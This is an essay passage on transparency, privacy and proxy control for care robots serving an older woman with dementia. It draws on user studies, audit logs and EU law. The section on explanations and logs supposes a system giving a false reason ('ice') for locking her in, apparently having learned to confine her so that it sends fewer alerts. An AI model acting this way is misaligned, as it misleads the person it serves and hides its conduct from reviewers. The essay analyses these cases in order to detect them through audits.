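Chang and colleagues showed their storyboards to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and to nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. Most came from lower-income areas. The healthy participants mostly wanted a machine that did what they told it and otherwise stayed in the background. Most of those with memory problems wanted a more visible one that would join family discussions and speak up for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman wanted her legal papers to give the machine a role in carrying out her wishes.

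The researchers conclude that a machine should change from a tool to a coach, and later to an advocate, as its user declines. This is attractive, but an advocate has to be on someone's side. Caregivers in the same study wanted control of the bot because they felt responsible for the older person. If Matthew controls María's advocate, it is like a lawyer who takes instructions from the other party. The researchers recognise that the machine's role may depend on whom it works for, and María needs to know who that is before she confides in it.

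A machine that reports only true events can still help a son take away his parent's freedom if he chooses which events it reports. It might mention every stumble and leave out the forty evenings on which María cooked for herself without trouble. A healthy woman of 80 therefore gave the machine too much credit when she thought it would be objective, "simply telling you stuff that happened", unlike a son who might want to take away your freedom.

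Nearly everyone wanted the machine to keep something private, but they disagreed about what. A woman of 71 with memory problems feared it would "rat you out" to children who asked about her driving. A man of 69, also with memory problems, said his children would need to know if he often made serious mistakes with money. Some caregivers wanted to hide a relative's decline from the wider family, while others worried that the machine might report their own remarks to the police. Caregivers also feared getting too many alerts, so telling them more would not always leave them better informed.

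The participants were reacting to imaginary machines. Only one had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, and all those with memory problems were well enough to consent to the study. For Matthew, the findings are therefore a better guide to what María might have wanted in her third year than in her tenth.

Zhong and Schmiedel found a similar disagreement in an institution. Their 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They agreed that the robot must eventually accept a resident's refusal to go to therapy, though everyone except the residents wanted it to try some persuasion first. Therapists wanted to hear about refusals so that they could step in. Caregivers generally accepted that conversations with the robot should stay confidential, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition.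 One resident expressed conviction that the robot would not repeat what it was told, and chose the card marked "trust" to explain why this mattered.

Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents may feel that staff are watching them through the robot. They suggest that if the robot notices that a resident is unwell, it should ask her consent before telling the caregivers. But they would also have it notify staff when a resident refuses therapy or insists on walking back alone, and they don't propose asking her first. A refusal can reveal as much about a resident as a symptom can, so the robot could at least ask, "May I tell the therapist that you aren't coming?" If she says no, the therapist will still find out when she doesn't arrive.

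The three relatives did not want the robot to have information about the residents' families. This is reasonable, and it applies to Matthew too, since the system in his mother's house records him when he visits. Relatives who feel uneasy about being recorded have some idea of what it is like to live with the system.

Tian and colleagues found both support for monitoring and doubts about it among residents and staff alike. Some carers found alerts reassuring, while some older people thought them pointless at their age. In other cases the older person wanted more monitoring and the carer doubted its value. One carer asked what the older woman herself got out of it, and whether she wanted it. Nobody can answer that question for María from what people her age usually prefer.

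### Openness to Matthew as surveillance of María

Felzmann and colleagues adapt Weller's list of what different groups want from transparency. Developers want to find faults, users want to understand and challenge decisions, and regulators want to trace what went wrong. The organisation that deploys the system may want explanations that keep people comfortable enough to go on using it. The company could therefore give María explanations that serve its purposes better than hers.

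Robohub adds safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers to the list. Certifiers need to see how a system works before anyone relies on it, and investigators need to trace the internal process that led to an accident. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets separate, testable levels of transparency for different groups. This is useful for care machines because a system could be very open to engineers and still tell its user almost nothing. Professional guidance can have the same fault. Tamir points out that the American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for openness about AI towards both doctors and patients, but mention only doctors when they set out what to disclose.

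Much of the conflict between these groups comes from failing to separate information about the machine, such as its settings, errors and actions, from information about María, such as how she slept and what she said. People need the first kind to hold the machine and its owners to account, whereas the second kind mostly gives them power over her. Matthew's app probably shows him a great deal about his mother and very little about the system.

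A better arrangement would separate the two as far as possible:

- **María** should be able to learn anything the system holds about her, and who has looked at it. If Matthew opened the kitchen camera at ten o'clock, she is entitled to know.
- **Her proxy** should know what the system can do, how its settings have changed and how often it has overridden her. The proxy also needs enough information about María to make the decision at hand. This does not include her conversations.
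- **Care staff** should get what their work requires, such as a missed dose or a fall, and María should choose in advance what else they may hear.
- **The outside reviewer** should see the full record, including what Matthew and the company have done, and should not pass María's private life on to either of them.

While María has capacity, Matthew is only a relative and has no claim to any of this information unless she agrees. If he later becomes her proxy for a decision about the door, he needs to know about the door, but that does not entitle him to a continuous feed from her bedroom.

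A record of an override describes both the machine and the person, so information about one can never be completely separated from information about the other. "Door locked at 8:00; María pulled at the handle for four minutes and cried" is evidence about the lock, but also about one of the worst moments of her day. A proxy needs to know this happened to judge whether the lock is harming her, but can learn of it without hearing a recording.

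### When María cannot keep hold of an explanation

María may understand at seven in the evening that the door will lock at eight, and forget by half past. Telling her is still useful, because she can use most explanations without remembering them for long. If she is deciding whether to go out before eight, she needs the information only until she has decided. If she is frightened because the handle won't turn, an explanation may calm her even if she forgets it ten minutes later. Telling her also treats her as an adult who is entitled to know what is happening in her own house.

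The system could repeat the information at intervals, but a notice every 15 minutes would interrupt María 64 times in a 16-hour day. It would usually be better to tell her when she reaches for the handle and can act on the information, although a voice from the ceiling might startle her. Huang and colleagues, as summarised by Felzmann and colleagues, similarly argue that people need to know what a robot would do in critical situations, but not in every situation.

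A lasting visible signal requires María to remember the least. It could be a sign on the door with the locking times, or a shutter that covers the camera whenever it is off. She still has to notice and understand it, and a small red light may mean nothing to her. Felzmann and colleagues say that what works for other users may not work for vulnerable ones, and that researchers still have to gather evidence about what does. They want designers to test whether people understand the information and to watch how they behave when they get it. A nurse could do a simple test by standing with María in front of the open shutter and asking her whether anyone can see them.

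Telling a proxy cannot replace any of these signals. María is just as frightened in front of the locked door when Matthew knows why it is locked, and she cannot use his knowledge to decide whether to go out at half past seven. Telling only him would also make it easier to stop talking to her about the system altogether.

The signals cannot replace the proxy either, because each one concerns a single evening. María will not remember that the door has been shut on 200 evenings in a row, or that the company moved the locking time from ten o'clock to eight. Someone with a longer memory has to notice the pattern and ask for a reason. Matthew should not be the only person doing this, because he sleeps better when the door is locked.

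Disclosure can upset her, as the news of her husband's death does. She can do very little with that news, but if she learns that a camera is on, she can leave the room or tell the robot to turn it off. If she is distressed every time she finds out that Matthew can see her, he should remove the camera rather than the light that shows it is on.

### Explanations, logs and audits

Suppose María asks why the door is locked and the robot answers that it is icy outside. The answer may be false even if nobody programmed the robot to lie. A system that has learned from data when to lock a door may have no stored reason to report. If a language model produces the explanation, it generates a plausible sentence that may leave out what caused the robot to lock the door.

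Designers may also simplify explanations on purpose. Felzmann and colleagues describe work by Avrunin, Rosenthal and Simmons on shortened explanations that only approximate a robot's policy but are easier to understand or remember. That trade-off is sensible for María when she is standing at the door, but a reviewer checking whether the policy is fair needs an exact explanation.

People's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to its accuracy. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Felzmann and colleagues also summarise, numerical explanations seemed more open and competent, while explanations in words made the robot seem more predictable. Fischer warns that honest information can also mislead, because people who learn that a robot has advanced abilities assume that it has the simpler ones too. If the robot can chat about choir music, María may assume that it would hear her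 calling from the bathroom.

A log lets a reviewer compare the system's explanation with what happened. Suppose the system locked the door on 50 of the last 60 evenings and gave ice as the reason each time. If the temperature fell below freezing on only 15 evenings, ice can explain at most 15 of the 50 times the door was locked. The reviewer should then look for another cause. Perhaps Matthew changed a setting, or perhaps the system has learned that it sends fewer alerts when María stays in.

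To be useful for this, the log should contain the time of each override, the sensor readings, the settings and software version, and what the system told María. The company should not be able to change these entries later, so somebody else has to keep a copy. Even an accurate log contains only what its designers decided to record. If no sensor registers María standing silently in the hall in her coat, the log will contain no sign of it.

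In an audit, the reviewer could also rerun the same evening through the system with one detail changed, such as the temperature, to see whether it still locked the door. She could talk to María, and to a nurse who had visited without looking at the log first, so that she wasn't only checking one part of the system against another.

A log detailed enough for all this is also a record of María's private life that she never chose to keep. Once the reviewer has checked the private details, she should therefore have the company delete them, and keep the dates, settings and overrides for longer. Without those records, nobody could see how the system's power over María had grown in ten years.

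### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires those who decide how to use personal data to say, in clear and plain language, who they are, what data they process, why, and for how long. Felzmann and colleagues distinguish this transparency in advance from the ability to trace the processing step by step afterwards. The regulation also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Shutting María in on the machine's own judgement is arguably such a decision. The regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, add that people should be able to get an explanation and have a human intervene.

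The same researchers doubt that meeting these requirements is enough. In *Transparency You Can Trust* (2019), they treat transparency as communication between providers and users, and argue that its value depends partly on how trustworthy the provider seems in context. A notice about the camera might reassure María if her doctor explained it but alarm her if it came from a company she had never heard of.

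The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals more directly with the first item in the table. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. People must be told clearly, and no later than their first interaction with the system. María's first interaction was ten years ago, and she may no longer be the observant person the exception describes. A recital asks providers to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is meant for them. A provider who took that seriously would repeat the disclosure after the day of installation.

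Article 50 also requires deployers of systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, to inform the people exposed to them. A care home that used such a system would have to tell its residents. Matthew probably would not have to tell his mother, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The company might still have to tell her if it runs the system itself.

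Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The evening hymn would probably not fall under the ban. A system that used María's memory loss to sell her the same expensive upgrade every month might, and if it did, telling her about the scheme would not make it lawful.

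None of these provisions expressly requires the robot to tell María, at the door, that it has just locked her in. She may be entitled to an explanation if she asks, but if she thinks the damp has made the door stick, she will not know to ask.
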